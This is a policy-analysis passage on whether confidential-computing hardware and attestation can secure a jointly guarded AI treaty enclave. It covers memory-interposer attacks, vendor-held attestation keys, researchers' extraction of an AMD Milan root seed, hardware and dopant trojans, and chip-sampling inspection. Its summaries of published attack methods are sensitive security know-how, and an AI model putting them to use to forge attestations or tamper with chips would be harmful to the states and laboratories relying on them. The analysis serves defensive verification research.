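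Some software attacks break the enclave. *Mior* (September 2026) misdirects the memory traffic of AMD's security processor while the machine starts, so the processor never sets up some of its protections. A malicious operator can then read and change the protected memory or forge attestation reports without physical access. Locking the server in a room would not prevent this if one state still controlled its software.

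### Guards, cameras and sealed rooms

The natural defense is to keep the machine in a guarded room. Every interposer attack requires physical access to the server, and a treaty enclave might have only a few servers to guard. Chuang and colleagues similarly advise users to make sure they trust their cloud provider. They note that after TEE.fail, several projects began to verify that a machine was in a secure facility, or to accept only particular processors on an approved list.

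Under a treaty, the guards usually work for one of the parties. If American officers guard a server in the United States, they protect a Chinese model's weights from burglars but not from the US government. De Meulemeester and colleagues include access compelled by law enforcement or a government among the ways an attacker could install an interposer, along with data-centre insiders and tampering during delivery. KU Leuven likewise mentions maintenance staff and state surveillance. The host's cameras have the same problem, because the host can edit the recording.

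Joint guarding is a better answer. Inspectors from both states could open the server together, compare its boards and memory modules with a reference, then seal the room and watch the door. An interposer is a physical object, so a careful search before the test has a fair chance of finding one. The search would have to include the memory modules because an attacker could swap in altered ones. It would not find a change made inside a chip at the factory. Watching for odd behaviour afterwards is less dependable. The older DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which might reveal them, but DDRop runs at full speed.

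The less time an attacker needs in the room, the less warning the guards get. The tested processors are commercial products, so a state can buy the same server, memory and motherboard elsewhere and spend years researching and practising an attack that needs only a short visit. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) gives about three minutes for TEE.fail, and De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop's board can be installed within minutes. After that, the attacker works through software. Two technicians left unguarded during a single repair may therefore have enough time to carry out the physical part of an attack.

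An attacker with a practice machine may not have to enter the guarded room. Suppose Chinese inspectors watch the server in Virginia day and night while the laboratory sends its weights from Shanghai. A US agency extracts the key from an identical Intel server in another state, intercepts the connection and replies with a forged report. The laboratory then encrypts its weights for the wrong machine, and the inspectors see nothing unusual.

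Accepting only listed processors would defeat that version of the attack if the inspectors recorded the right processor's identity at the machine. They could also bring the weights in on an encrypted disk and load them there. Both precautions fail if someone attacked the listed machine before the inspectors arrived, because the key stolen from it would still work. Joint custody therefore has to start early, ideally when the two sides buy the server. Buying it at short notice from ordinary stock would leave less time for anyone to tamper with it.

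The period after the test is easier to manage. Nertney explains that the keys protecting the virtual machine and the GPU's memory disappear when the virtual machine closes or the GPU resets. Someone who attacks the server the next day should find no weights, but could steal its attestation key and forge the next result. The two sides could keep guarding the server between tests or destroy its processors after each one, which would be cheap compared with the value of a frontier model.

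Physical attack therefore looks manageable for a few machines under continuous joint guard. But each state must station people at the enclave, possibly on its rival's soil, and rely on them for much of what it would otherwise trust the processor to do. If one side controls the building, there is no joint guard, and a careful state should treat a valid remote attestation report from the tested processors as little more than the host's word.

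### How far the results carry

These attacks set an upper limit on the protection that the tested products provide. An attacker with a $159 device, brief physical access and control of the server's software can defeat TDX on DDR5. The old estimate of $170,000 for such an attack was more than a hundred times too high. The real level of protection may be lower still, since intelligence agencies do not publish their methods and the cost of the known ones has fallen quickly.

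The four attacks all target large server memory outside the processor's package, and they work because vendors left out certain protections for reasons of size and cost. They do not show that every enclave must fail. SGX on personal computers once had some of those protections, and Nvidia's encrypted links have others today. A treaty machine could run more slowly than a cloud business could tolerate, so it might be able to check every block of memory for freshness.

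Another option is to keep all secret data inside one sealed package, so that an interposer could not read it. An attacker would then have to open the package and probe the chip itself, which is the expensive work Ansari had in mind.

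## Who makes, holds and can misuse the attestation keys

A chip's maker can forge attestations without having to steal a key from the memory wires, as an outside attacker might. Intel, AMD and Nvidia each certify the keys derived from secrets fused into their chips, and each decides when those certificates stop being valid. In a shared enclave built from these chips, the Chinese side would depend on American companies to use that power honestly, while the American side would depend on them to keep others from getting it.

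### From the factory to the signed report

An Intel server processor carries two root secrets in its fuses. The root seal key protects data that a program stores on that machine, and Intel says it removes every trace of this key from its own systems after burning it in. Attestation depends on the other secret, the root provisioning key, and Intel keeps a copy of it. According to Morphisms' *Key Derivation*, a developer guide, Intel generates these provisioning keys at random in an offline facility and stores them all in databases. When a processor later requests a certificate, Intel derives the same key from its stored copy to confirm that the request came from a real Intel chip. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* says users therefore have to trust Intel to store its copy securely and use it only in the documented ways.

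The processor uses the root provisioning key to derive a certification key, which only a program signed by Intel can access. The certification key is used to certify the attestation key that signs reports. Intel signs a certificate for each platform's certification key and, under its *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4*, also issues the lists of revoked certificates.

Each AMD processor starts from a single 32-byte root seed in its fuses. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that the chip hashes this seed repeatedly to produce its attestation key, which depends on both the chip and the firmware version. One AMD web service supplies the certificates worldwide. Each certificate covers a particular physical processor with a particular set of firmware versions, according to IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*. The service also provides the revocation list, according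 to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025).

Cloud companies can have AMD processors sign with a different key, which identifies the company. According to Sakurai (2026) in *TEE Anchor*, this key comes from a seed that AMD's service manages for each company, so here AMD certainly holds the underlying secret. Sakurai writes that TEE vendors in general know either the attestation key or the secret behind it. Under AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), each product generation has its own root key, so a thief who took one could not certify keys for the other generations.

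Nvidia's chain runs from a root certificate through certificates for the chip model and for a "provisioner", which certifies the identity key fused into each GPU. NVIDIA (2026) describes who holds the certificate authorities for a different product, the switch trays that connect its GPUs. The root is in an internal company service, an intermediate authority is at headquarters, and the authorities that certify individual devices are at the manufacturing sites. The document does not cover GPUs, but their chain may work the same way, since it also has a provisioner. If so, someone at a factory could certify a fake GPU without access to the root key.

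| | Intel | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret in the chip | Root provisioning key | Root seed | Device identity key |
| Copy held by the vendor | Yes | The key or the secret behind it | Unclear from public documents |
| Certificate authority | Intel | AMD, with a root for each product generation | Nvidia |
| Revocation | Intel's list | AMD's list | Nvidia's online service |

### Vouching for a machine that does not exist

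Like an agency with a stolen key, someone who can use Intel's certificate authority could intercept the Chinese laboratory's weights, but they wouldn't need to attack an Intel chip. They would create a key pair on a laptop, certify that the public key belongs to an Intel processor with a plausible serial number, and sign a false report with the private key.

The laboratory's program does not detect the forgery, because all of its checks depend on the vendor or on values the forger could copy. Gloria Z ranks this dependence on the vendor among the hardest problems in using TEEs for treaties.

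A vendor with copies of its chips' secrets could also impersonate the specific processor used for the evaluation. The forged report would show that processor's identity, so inspectors who had recorded the identity could not detect the forgery by checking it.

The vendor also signs the firmware. Shen and Qin note that AMD ties each attestation key to a version number rather than to the firmware's exact contents, which lets it publish several releases under one number. A special build for one customer, signed by AMD and carrying an ordinary version number, would therefore receive the same key as the standard build. The H100 is stricter here because it mixes measurements of some firmware into its attestation key.

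The vendor also controls revocation, so it could stop a test by cancelling a genuine machine's certificate, or leave a stolen key in use by not revoking it. Stopping a test exposes no secrets, but a state that had failed an evaluation, or expected to, might welcome the delay.

### What a home government can order

US law offers several ways to pressure a chip vendor, but none clearly covers forcing it to issue a false attestation certificate. The nearest public precedent is from February 2016, when a federal magistrate in California used the All Writs Act of 1789 to order Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI get into a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government withdrew it the next month after finding another way into the phone. A magistrate in New York had meanwhile refused a similar request, so the courts never settled whether the government can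 compel a company to sign software.

That dispute was public, which made it easier for Apple to resist. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a court that sits in secret can order a named person to provide technical assistance with electronic surveillance while keeping the surveillance secret. Whether such an order could require a vendor to certify a false key is an open question. National security letters often ban disclosure too, but they are less suited to obtaining a false certification because they let the FBI demand only certain records from certain businesses, and a signing key is not one of those records.

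The government has much clearer power to stop a vendor from serving a foreign customer. Export-control and sanctions laws allow it to do so, which could cut a Chinese institute off from firmware updates or attestation services. If the enclave used Chinese chips, China's own broad National Intelligence Law of 2017 would matter. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and to keep what they know of it secret.

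There is no public evidence that Intel, AMD or Nvidia has ever certified a false key for a government. Doing so would risk the company's business with customers everywhere, which is a strong reason to refuse. But a successful secret order would leave no public evidence, so the clean record should reassure a Chinese official much less than it reassures a bank. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors based in one country. That judgement holds even if every vendor has behaved perfectly so far, because a government could still demand a false key later.

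### How researchers took a root seed from AMD's Milan

A vendor's good conduct does not help if someone else can extract the secret from the chip. Shen and Qin, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, extracted it from an AMD EPYC 7413 using only software. The chip is from the Milan generation, AMD's first with SEV-SNP. They needed full control of the host machine and the ability to rewrite its firmware storage, which an operator can do through the server's remote-management controller without opening the case.

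The seed matters because AMD uses it to stop a machine from lying about its firmware version. Versions run from 0 to 255, and the chip computes a chain of values

s₂₅₅ = root seed, sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

where H is a hash function that nobody can run backwards. Firmware with version number v receives a secret made from sᵥ. Anyone who breaks into version 3 can therefore work out the secrets for versions 2, 1 and 0, but not the one for version 4. A verifier who insists on a report signed with the newest version's key should be safe from every flaw that AMD has since fixed. The real scheme repeats the process for several layers of firmware.

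The researchers' first step, MilanLaunchy, gave them control of AMD's security processor, the small separate core that manages the keys. Milan checks AMD's signature on the encrypted firmware file but doesn't check the decrypted result. By changing the decryption key, Shen and Qin made a file signed by AMD decrypt into something else. They tried about 2³² keys, which took a few minutes on average, until the first four bytes decrypted to an instruction to jump to another address. That address held their own program, which was still in memory from an earlier firmware file that the chip had rejected but not erased.

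AMD had disclosed the underlying flaw in 2021 and raised the firmware's version number in response. It could not change the faulty boot code, which is read-only, and Milan lets an operator reinstall the old firmware. The hash chain limited the damage as intended, and the intruders received only the secret for the oldest version.

The second step, BadFuse, bypassed the chain. AMD had blocked software from reading the seed's fuses after start-up, but not from writing to them. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but not back. Shen and Qin set one bit of the seed to 1, restarted the machine and checked whether the attestation key had changed. If it had, the bit had been 0; otherwise it was already 1. Repeating this for all 256 bits reveals the original seed, although it overwrites the copy in the chip.

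They also found a quicker route through an undocumented set of fuses, which can hold a public key that the chip uses instead of AMD's to approve firmware. An attacker who writes their own key there can sign firmware with version number 255, and the chip will give that firmware a secret equivalent to the root seed.

With the seed, an attacker can derive the key for any version, including versions AMD has not yet released. A machine running the vulnerable 2021 firmware can then report that it runs the latest release, and AMD's service will supply a genuine certificate for the matching key. Installing updates no longer helps, because an attacker who has the seed can falsely claim to have installed them.

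The full attack works on Milan. Shen and Qin found that the Zen 4 and Zen 5 generations also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first step. They did not show whether the fuses in those chips have the same weakness, which could matter if someone finds another way into the security processor. AMD replied that BadFuse needed no action because it depends on the earlier flaw, which was already disclosed. That is a poor answer for Milan owners, because the earlier flaw is permanent. Two states could exclude Milan from a shared enclave, but they should find it harder to dismiss the fact that researchers at a Chinese state institution extracted the seed from an American processor without AMD's help.

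### Certificates from both states

The simplest protection against an invented machine is for each state to issue its own certificate for the real one. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes hardware designs, has a specification for this. Under it, the owner of a certificate authority finds out which identity keys a device has, establishes trust in one of them, and installs a new certificate for it. Chinese and American officials could each certify the same chip at a joint ceremony, then reject any later report that lacked both certificates. The specification leaves revocation to others, so the treaty would need its own rules for revoking certificates.

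Sakurai's TEE Anchor does something similar with existing, unmodified processors. An organisation reads the unique identifier of each processor it manages and signs a certificate for it. A remote user checks the vendor's attestation as usual, then confirms that the processor in the report is on the organisation's list. The organisation can also remove a compromised machine from its list without waiting for the vendor. The prototype supports Intel, AMD and Arm processors and added about 5 milliseconds to each Intel check.

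This would stop an agency from using a key extracted from an identical server elsewhere, because the vendor's certificate ties that key to a different processor. The vendor could still get around it by certifying a second key for the listed identifier. Sakurai assumes that the vendor and the organisation can be trusted, and does not cover attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines or who tampered with them before delivery.

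Sakurai compares TEE Anchor with the Proof of Cloud Alliance, in which several independent organisations keep a shared register of processors and their locations. Members may witness a machine in person, and a majority must vote to add it. Sakurai regards this as costly for ordinary companies, but it is closer to what two rivals need, provided both must approve each machine instead of a majority.

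The chip would have to generate a new secret after delivery, in front of both sides, and sign with that, so that the vendor's copies of the old one could not be used either. The states would then no longer have to trust the vendor's databases, but they would still have to trust its chip design to choose the secret at random and not leak it.

### Taking approval away from the vendor

Certificates show whether a machine is genuine, but the vendor still decides which firmware it will run. Baker and colleagues suggest in a footnote that it may be feasible to transfer this authority to a chosen verifier by revoking the vendor's key in the chip. The machine would then reject any firmware, including the vendor's updates, that the verifier had not signed.

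Milan's undocumented fuses show that a commercial chip can contain such a mechanism, and that it is dangerous if the wrong person uses it first. In a treaty machine, the transfer would have to happen once, under joint supervision, and the chip would then have to lock the fuses against further writing. A single verifier would have the same power to cheat that the vendor had given up, so both states would need to sign each firmware release. To do that responsibly, they would need the vendor's source code. If either state refused to sign, the machine would keep running its old firmware, including any flaws in it.

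### Identities that no factory issues

Gloria Z argues that verifying where a key came from will always require trusting someone, unless the chip's identity comes from its own physical structure. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit that measures tiny accidental differences between chips, such as whether each memory cell settles at 0 or 1 at power-on. The chip corrects the noise in these readings and turns them into a key each time it starts, so no factory has to inject the key or store a copy.

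A PUF removes the database, but chips still need enrolment: someone must record which public key belongs to which chip before anyone can recognise it. The vendor also designs the circuit, so a dishonest vendor could replace the PUF with a formula whose values look random but which the vendor can predict. The chip would behave normally in every test of its output.

Timing measurements can identify a GPU without any special circuit. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, ran a program that records how long each of a GPU's processing units takes to fetch data from different parts of memory. These times depend on the distances and routes inside the chip, so they form a characteristic pattern. Over six hours at full load, the timings for a typical unit varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. A simple classifier assigned all 358 units from two GPUs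 to the correct GPU.

The perfect score is less impressive because the GPUs were different products with different numbers of processing units. A treaty would require telling apart two chips of the same model, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier work for the claim that timing can do this. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, report re-identifying GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. They propose fingerprints because an adversary with physical access might extract the keys that existing location checks depend on.

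A fingerprint does not show what firmware the GPU runs, and it cannot protect a secret. Alpay and Alpay limit their guarantee to cooperative hosts. A fingerprint might still be useful inside a jointly guarded room, where inspectors could run the timing program themselves to check that nobody had replaced a GPU since their last visit.

### Three signatures and one flaw

States could also spread the risk by requiring several parties to countersign each attestation. Suppose that China, the United States and a third country must all sign, and that each key has a 5 per cent chance of compromise over the life of the agreement. The figure is only for illustration. If the failures are independent, a forger obtains all three keys with probability

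0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 0.0125 per cent, one chance in 8,000.

Now suppose that all three keys sit in the same model of chip, and that the 5 per cent is the chance that someone finds a flaw in that model. One discovery exposes every key, and the risk of forgery stays near 5 per cent however many countries sign. Most real arrangements would fall in between. If c is the chance of a shared flaw and p the chance that each key fails on its own, the total is

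c + (1 − c)p³

With c at 1 per cent and p at 5 per cent, the risk is about 1.01 per cent, nearly all of it from the shared flaw. The parties would reduce the risk more by keeping their keys in devices of different designs than by adding a fourth signatory.

The same problem arises if all three countries check only the vendor's report before signing, because one good forgery would deceive them all. They would have to check different evidence. For example, one could inspect the machine while another compares its identity with the register.

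Requiring every signature also lets any party block the process. If each has a 5 per cent chance of failing or refusing to sign a given test, about 14 per cent of tests will stall. Accepting any two of the three signatures would cut that to 0.7 per cent, but would raise the independent risk of forgery from 0.0125 to 0.7 per cent. It would also let two friendly governments outvote the third, which neither rival is likely to accept. Hostile states are probably better off letting any party block a test, because a stalled test reveals nothing.

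### When a signature algorithm weakens

None of these arrangements would help if the mathematics behind the signatures failed, for example because researchers found a way to compute a secret key from a public one in ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme based on elliptic curves.

The discovery would affect all three vendors, because each uses ECDSA. AMD's processors sign their attestation reports with it, and Intel supports it on every product with TDX. Certificates reproduced in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* show that it is also used by the services that supply reference measurements and revocation status for the H100's chip family. A forger could work from certificates that anyone can download, without stealing a key, so guarding the factories and databases would not prevent the forgery.

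Some of the repair would be routine. The vendors could issue new certificates under a different signature scheme, and firmware updates might let existing chips sign with it. Read-only code and fixed circuits would be harder to fix. Milan's boot code, for example, accepts firmware only if it has a signature of the older RSA type, from a key whose fingerprint is part of that code. Anyone who learned to forge that signature could approve their own firmware as version 255 and collect the root seed, much as Shen and Qin did by changing the fuses.

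New governance hardware could have the same flaw. Ansari describes a proposal to put thousands of small licensing blocks on each AI chip, with ECDSA circuits and public keys in memory fixed at manufacture. Changing the algorithm would mean replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues warn that flaws of this kind could require replacing millions of chips. The states could afford to replace the few chips in a shared enclave, but they would need to have agreed in advance on what to buy and who would inspect it.

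The timing of disclosure would be a harder problem between rivals, because the researchers might tell their own government first. That government could then have weeks or months in which it was able to forge reports that the other side still trusted. A state worried about this could refuse to accept any result on a vendor's signature alone, and have its own inspectors beside the machine for every test.

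## Whether a finished chip can be checked for hidden changes

Inspectors beside the machine can't see inside its processor, which might contain a hardware trojan, a malicious change hidden in the chip during design or manufacture. If a Chinese institute could confirm that an American processor had no trojan, the vendor's nationality would matter much less.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) argues that advanced chips are very hard to verify unless the parties build them cooperatively. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors and dozens of layers, and no known technique can image them all without destroying the chip. There is also no known way to prove that another chip is identical to the destroyed one.

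The inspector also needs a design to compare the chip with. AI chip vendors do not publish their full layouts, and Harack and colleagues expect companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and their home governments, to resist any inspection that might reveal trade secrets.

### Taking a chip apart

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, tested how well an inspector with the layout file could find changes in older chips. One team introduced ten small differences between each of four chips and its layout file, and another team looked for them. The chips were made with 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre processes. A smaller number means smaller features, and Nvidia's H100 is made with a 4-nanometre-class process.

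The searchers milled away the package, dissolved the silicon from the back and photographed the bottom layer with an electron microscope. Software then compared the images with the layout, cell by cell. A cell is a small ready-made circuit, usually for one logical operation, that designers take from a library to assemble a chip. On each chip, four of the changes replaced filler with a working cell, and six replaced one working cell with another.

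The last column of the table comes from a later analysis of the same images, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026).

| Process | Cells | Area imaged | Imaging time | Changes found | False alarms | Pairs of different cells with matching images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 | 0 |
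| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 | 5 |

Finding 37 of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells is impressive, but all three misses were swapped cells on the most modern chip tested. Imaging is also slow. At the rate for the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph a single layer of the H100, which measures 814 square millimetres. The H100's smaller features would need finer images, which would take even longer. A government could use many microscopes at once, but it would struggle to inspect hundreds of chips.

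Dorschel and colleagues tested whether better images would have prevented the misses. They compared cells by the positions of their vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots, and averaged many examples of each cell to remove noise. This method found all the planted changes, including the three the original team had missed. But they also found pairs of cells that had different functions but the same pattern of dots. Many of these pairs are opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. Reducing noise would not help tell such cells apart, although a technique that shows more than the dots might.

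To show the danger, they designed a backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre one, makes the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could read the keys in protected memory. They did not manufacture the chip. Testing would also expose this simple backdoor, because forbidden operations would succeed. A version that waited for a secret trigger would need many more swaps.

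Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers avoid lookalike cells, and doing so would make a chip only slightly slower or larger. This is good advice for a designer who distrusts the factory, but it helps a rival state much less, because the designer is one of the parties the state suspects.

### Trojans made by altering dopants

A trojan can leave every cell and wire in place. To make transistors, manufacturers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon, and the type of dopant determines how each region conducts. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues designed trojans that change only the dopants in a few transistors, so that a circuit's output is always 0 or always 1.

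Their main target was a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. It produces each 128-bit number r by encrypting a value c with a key K, using the standard cipher AES:

r = AES_K(c)

Normally, K and c are secret and random. Becker and colleagues altered four of the 32 transistors in each storage circuit that holds a bit of K, which made K a constant known to the attacker. They did the same to all but n bits of c. The attacker then needs at most 2ⁿ guesses to find r, instead of 2¹²⁸. If n is 32, that is about 4.3 billion guesses, which an ordinary computer can try quickly.

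The output still looks random to anyone who does not know the constants, and it passed the standard statistical tests from NIST, the US standards agency. When powered on, the generator also tests itself by comparing a 32-bit checksum with a stored value, but an attacker can search in advance for constants that produce the right checksum, which takes about two billion tries on average.

If a trojan made a shared enclave's random numbers guessable, someone who guessed them could work out the keys the enclave creates at boot and decrypt the weights as they are sent to it. The same trojan would defeat the plan of having a chip generate a fresh secret in front of both sides after delivery.

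Becker and colleagues tested their designs in simulation and expected microscope images to miss the changes. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues found in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that an electron microscope can reveal them. They took a real chip that used the same technique to hide a circuit from copiers, and polished it down to where the metal contacts meet the silicon. The microscope's beam charges the surface, and each contact looks lighter or darker depending on how easily the silicon beneath it can replace lost electrons. They could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon.

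Telling all four apart can require a higher magnification than imaging a layer of wiring, and 16 times as many images. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that 77 images would cover an encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates at the lower magnification, which implies up to about 1,200 images at the higher one.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, calls dopant trojans "nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy". That is too strong as a general claim, but it may be fair for an AI chip. Sugawara and colleagues' chip was made with a 180-nanometre process, and its features were far larger than the H100's. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) takes their result into account and still describes detection as extremely difficult in practice for large modern designs.

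### Looking through the silicon

Methods that leave the chip intact show much less detail. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a cheap one that works on chips already soldered to a circuit board. Silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength of about 1,070 nanometres, so a digital camera with its infrared filter removed can photograph the circuits through the back of the chip if the packaging leaves the back exposed.

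Huang's sharpest image, of a chip made in a 55-nanometre process, covered 1.13 microns per pixel. A typical logic gate on a 28-nanometre chip is only about 0.8 microns tall, so individual gates blur together at that resolution. Blocks of memory are much larger, and Huang expects to measure their size to within a few rows, even on chips with features below 10 nanometres. The paper includes sample images but does not report a success rate for detecting planted trojans.

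Huang proposes combining the camera with a self-test inside the chip. A trojan that faked the right answers would need extra circuitry, and a sufficiently demanding test would require enough of it for the camera to see. By a rough calculation, the extra circuitry would cover several square microns on a 28-nanometre chip.

One product already uses infrared inspection. The Baochip-1x is a small processor with a published logic design, and a board carrying it went on sale in March 2026 for $9.50. Huang's blog, bunnie studios, explains that a buyer can photograph the chip to rule out hidden blocks of memory where malicious software might survive a wipe. CNX Software's *Dabao board features open-source hardware Baochip-1x RISC-V MCU (Crowdfunding)* (2026) notes that no other popular board offers both an open chip design and this kind of inspection. However, the chip is made for small gadgets and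 is far from able to run a large AI model.

X-rays can show individual transistors without destroying the chip, but the method Huang describes needs a particle accelerator the size of a building. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) describes such techniques as still at an early stage. Huang also worries that someone could tamper with a chip on its way to or from the accelerator. This risk matters less to two governments than to an ordinary buyer, because they could escort the chip both ways.

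### Destroying some chips to judge the rest

When inspection destroys a chip, the buyers can inspect only a sample. Suppose they have N chips, of which m are altered, and they destroy n at random. If inspection always recognises an altered chip, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 1,000 chips and 100 destroyed, the chance is about 65 per cent if ten are altered but only 10 per cent if one is. To reach 95 per cent, the buyers would have to destroy 258 chips in the first case and 950 in the second.

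Imperfect inspection lowers these figures. If inspectors recognised an altered chip only half the time, the 65 per cent would fall to about 40 per cent and the 10 per cent to 5 per cent.

Inspecting a sample of chips is a good deterrent when cheating requires altering many of them, for example to hide a large training run from monitors built into a data centre's processors. It fails when altering one chip is enough. Harack and colleagues give the example of a single chip that lets an outsider into a protected group of AI chips, where the outsider could access large amounts of unencrypted data.

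A shared enclave needs only a few chips, and the two states can choose them at random too, so it is less like the second case than it might look. Suppose they buy 1,000 chips, destroy 100 to inspect them and draw eight of the rest for the enclave. A single altered chip has a 0.8 per cent chance of ending up inside. Altering more chips raises the chance that one gets in, but also the chance that inspectors find one. A cheat's best choice is to alter about nine, which gives only about a 3 per cent chance of escaping the inspectors and getting a chip into the enclave.

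Those odds hold only if joint guards watch the chips from the moment of the draw, because otherwise someone could swap them afterwards. They also assume that inspectors can examine 100 chips thoroughly. At the rate for 28-nanometre chips, imaging a single layer of 100 H100s would take one microscope about 350 years. Inspectors could search only critical areas, such as the key storage and the random number generator, but would miss a trojan anywhere else.

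Choosing chips at random does not protect against a change to the design or to the masks, the stencils a factory uses to print every chip in a production run. Every chip would carry the trojan, including all eight in the enclave. Inspectors could expose it by destroying a single chip, but only if they could recognise what they saw. A vendor acting for its government would have a strong reason to cheat this way.

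### Simple enough to inspect, fast enough for AI

Harack and colleagues expect chips that a buyer can verify after manufacture to be slower, because they would need larger features and fewer layers. The slowdown would probably be worst for AI processors and the chips that link them, which have gained the most from recent manufacturing advances.

The most modern process at which Puschner and colleagues found every planted change was 40 nanometres. Nvidia's Tesla M2090, a 40-nanometre processor from 2011, performed about 1.3 trillion calculations a second. The H100 can do nearly 1,000 trillion, though at lower precision and with the help of better design as well as smaller transistors. A treaty test could run slowly, so speed alone might not rule out the older chip. But the M2090 has only 6 gigabytes of memory, so storing a model of 229 billion parameters at one byte each would take about 40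 M2090s. Each has around 3 billion transistors and would still take years to image on one microscope.

Much simpler chips could store keys or check signatures, and for much the same reason nuclear arms-control researchers have used decades-old processors to measure warheads. Harack and colleagues say rivals could either manufacture the fast chips together or arrange the system so that its security does not depend on them.

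### Why a clean result is not proof

A positive finding can be strong evidence. If inspectors found a swapped cell in the circuit that guards the keys, both states could look at the same images and open another chip from the batch to check.

A clean result is much weaker evidence, because it covers only the kinds of change the method can reveal. In all these experiments, researchers looked for changes that they or their colleagues had devised. Becker and colleagues knew of no reported trojan in a real product, so nobody can say how well the success rates would hold against an intelligence agency's work. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

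The comparison also treats the layout as correct, so it cannot detect a weakness in the layout itself. Puschner et al. and Dorschel et al. both assume that the designer is honest and the factory or courier is not. The writable fuses that exposed the root seed in AMD's Milan processors were, as far as anyone knows, part of the intended design, so this inspection would not have flagged them. With enough money and joint guards, a Chinese institute could make it very unlikely that anyone had tampered with its eight chips, but it would have no comparable way to rule out a weakness that Nvidia had designed into every chip it sold.

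## How China and Germany received foreign trusted platform modules

China and Germany have both had to decide whether to trust a foreign security chip that they could not fully check, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). PC makers began fitting this small, standardised chip in the early 2000s. It stores keys, records which software a computer loads as it boots, and can sign a report of that record. The chip's maker usually certifies a secret key inside it, much as Intel and Nvidia do with their processors. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, writes the specification. In 2013 the group's board included Microsoft, Intel, AMD and IBM, as well as Germany's Infineon and China's Lenovo, according to Redmondmag's *German Agency Sees Security Issues with Windows 8 and TPM 2.0* (2013).

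### From a ban on foreign encryption to a Chinese chip

In 1999 China's government issued Directive 273, which effectively banned foreign encryption products, as Laskai and Segal (2019) explain in *The Encryption Debate in China*. Every encryption product on sale needed approval from a new regulator, which could also inspect a company's source code. Microsoft and other foreign companies protested, and in March 2000 officials limited the directive to products whose core function was encryption. That exempted laptops and web browsers, but not necessarily the security chips inside the laptops. In 2005 the regulator fined Hewlett-Packard for selling laptops with an unapproved security chip.

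China set up a trusted-computing cryptography group in 2006 because of security concerns, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. In December 2007 China published a specification for its own replacement for the TPM, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), a chip that does a similar job using Chinese algorithms.

From 2007, China's regulator treated TPMs as core encryption products, so foreign companies could no longer make or sell them there, according to the trade-barrier database of ECIPE, a Brussels think tank. A leaked US embassy cable (WikiLeaks 2008) describes a March 2008 rule that limited government purchases of cryptographic products for national security uses to a catalogue of approved products.

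A separate scheme, also from 2007, graded computer systems from one to five by the harm a failure could do. Operators of systems at level three or above had to use Chinese core technology and Chinese encryption algorithms. Laskai and Segal cite an industry estimate that these rules applied to well over half of China's commercial and public-sector IT spending in 2010, though enforcement was uneven.

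Laskai and Segal think the motives for the early rules were mainly economic, partly because Directive 273 covered companies but not government ministries, which had more secrets to protect. In 2003 China also ordered every wireless device to use a Chinese security standard called WAPI. It cited national security, but the Chinese companies allowed to license WAPI stood to earn fees from every foreign manufacturer. China dropped the order after Intel threatened to stop shipping Wi-Fi chips and the United States threatened a trade case. Security became a much stronger motive after Edward Snowden revealed details of US surveillance in 2013.

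### One standard, with a Chinese chip for China

The TPM 1.2 specification limited makers to a few Western algorithms. Version 2.0 let them choose others, which Microsoft's *Governments recognize the importance of TPM 2.0 through ISO adoption* (2015) calls "cryptographic agility". A TPM could then use the Chinese SM algorithms, including SM2 for signatures and SM3 for hashing.

China voted for TPM 2.0 when it became an international standard in June 2015. The Trusted Computing Group (2015) lists 23 countries that approved it, including Russia and the United States. Less than a year later, the group and China's trusted-computing standards committee held a joint conference in Beijing. The programme for the Trusted Computing Group's *2016 International Trusted Computing and Cloud Security Summit* (2016) included a talk by the Chinese chip maker NationZ on the SM algorithms in TPM 2.0, and a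 separate talk on using TPM 2.0 in a Chinese operating system.

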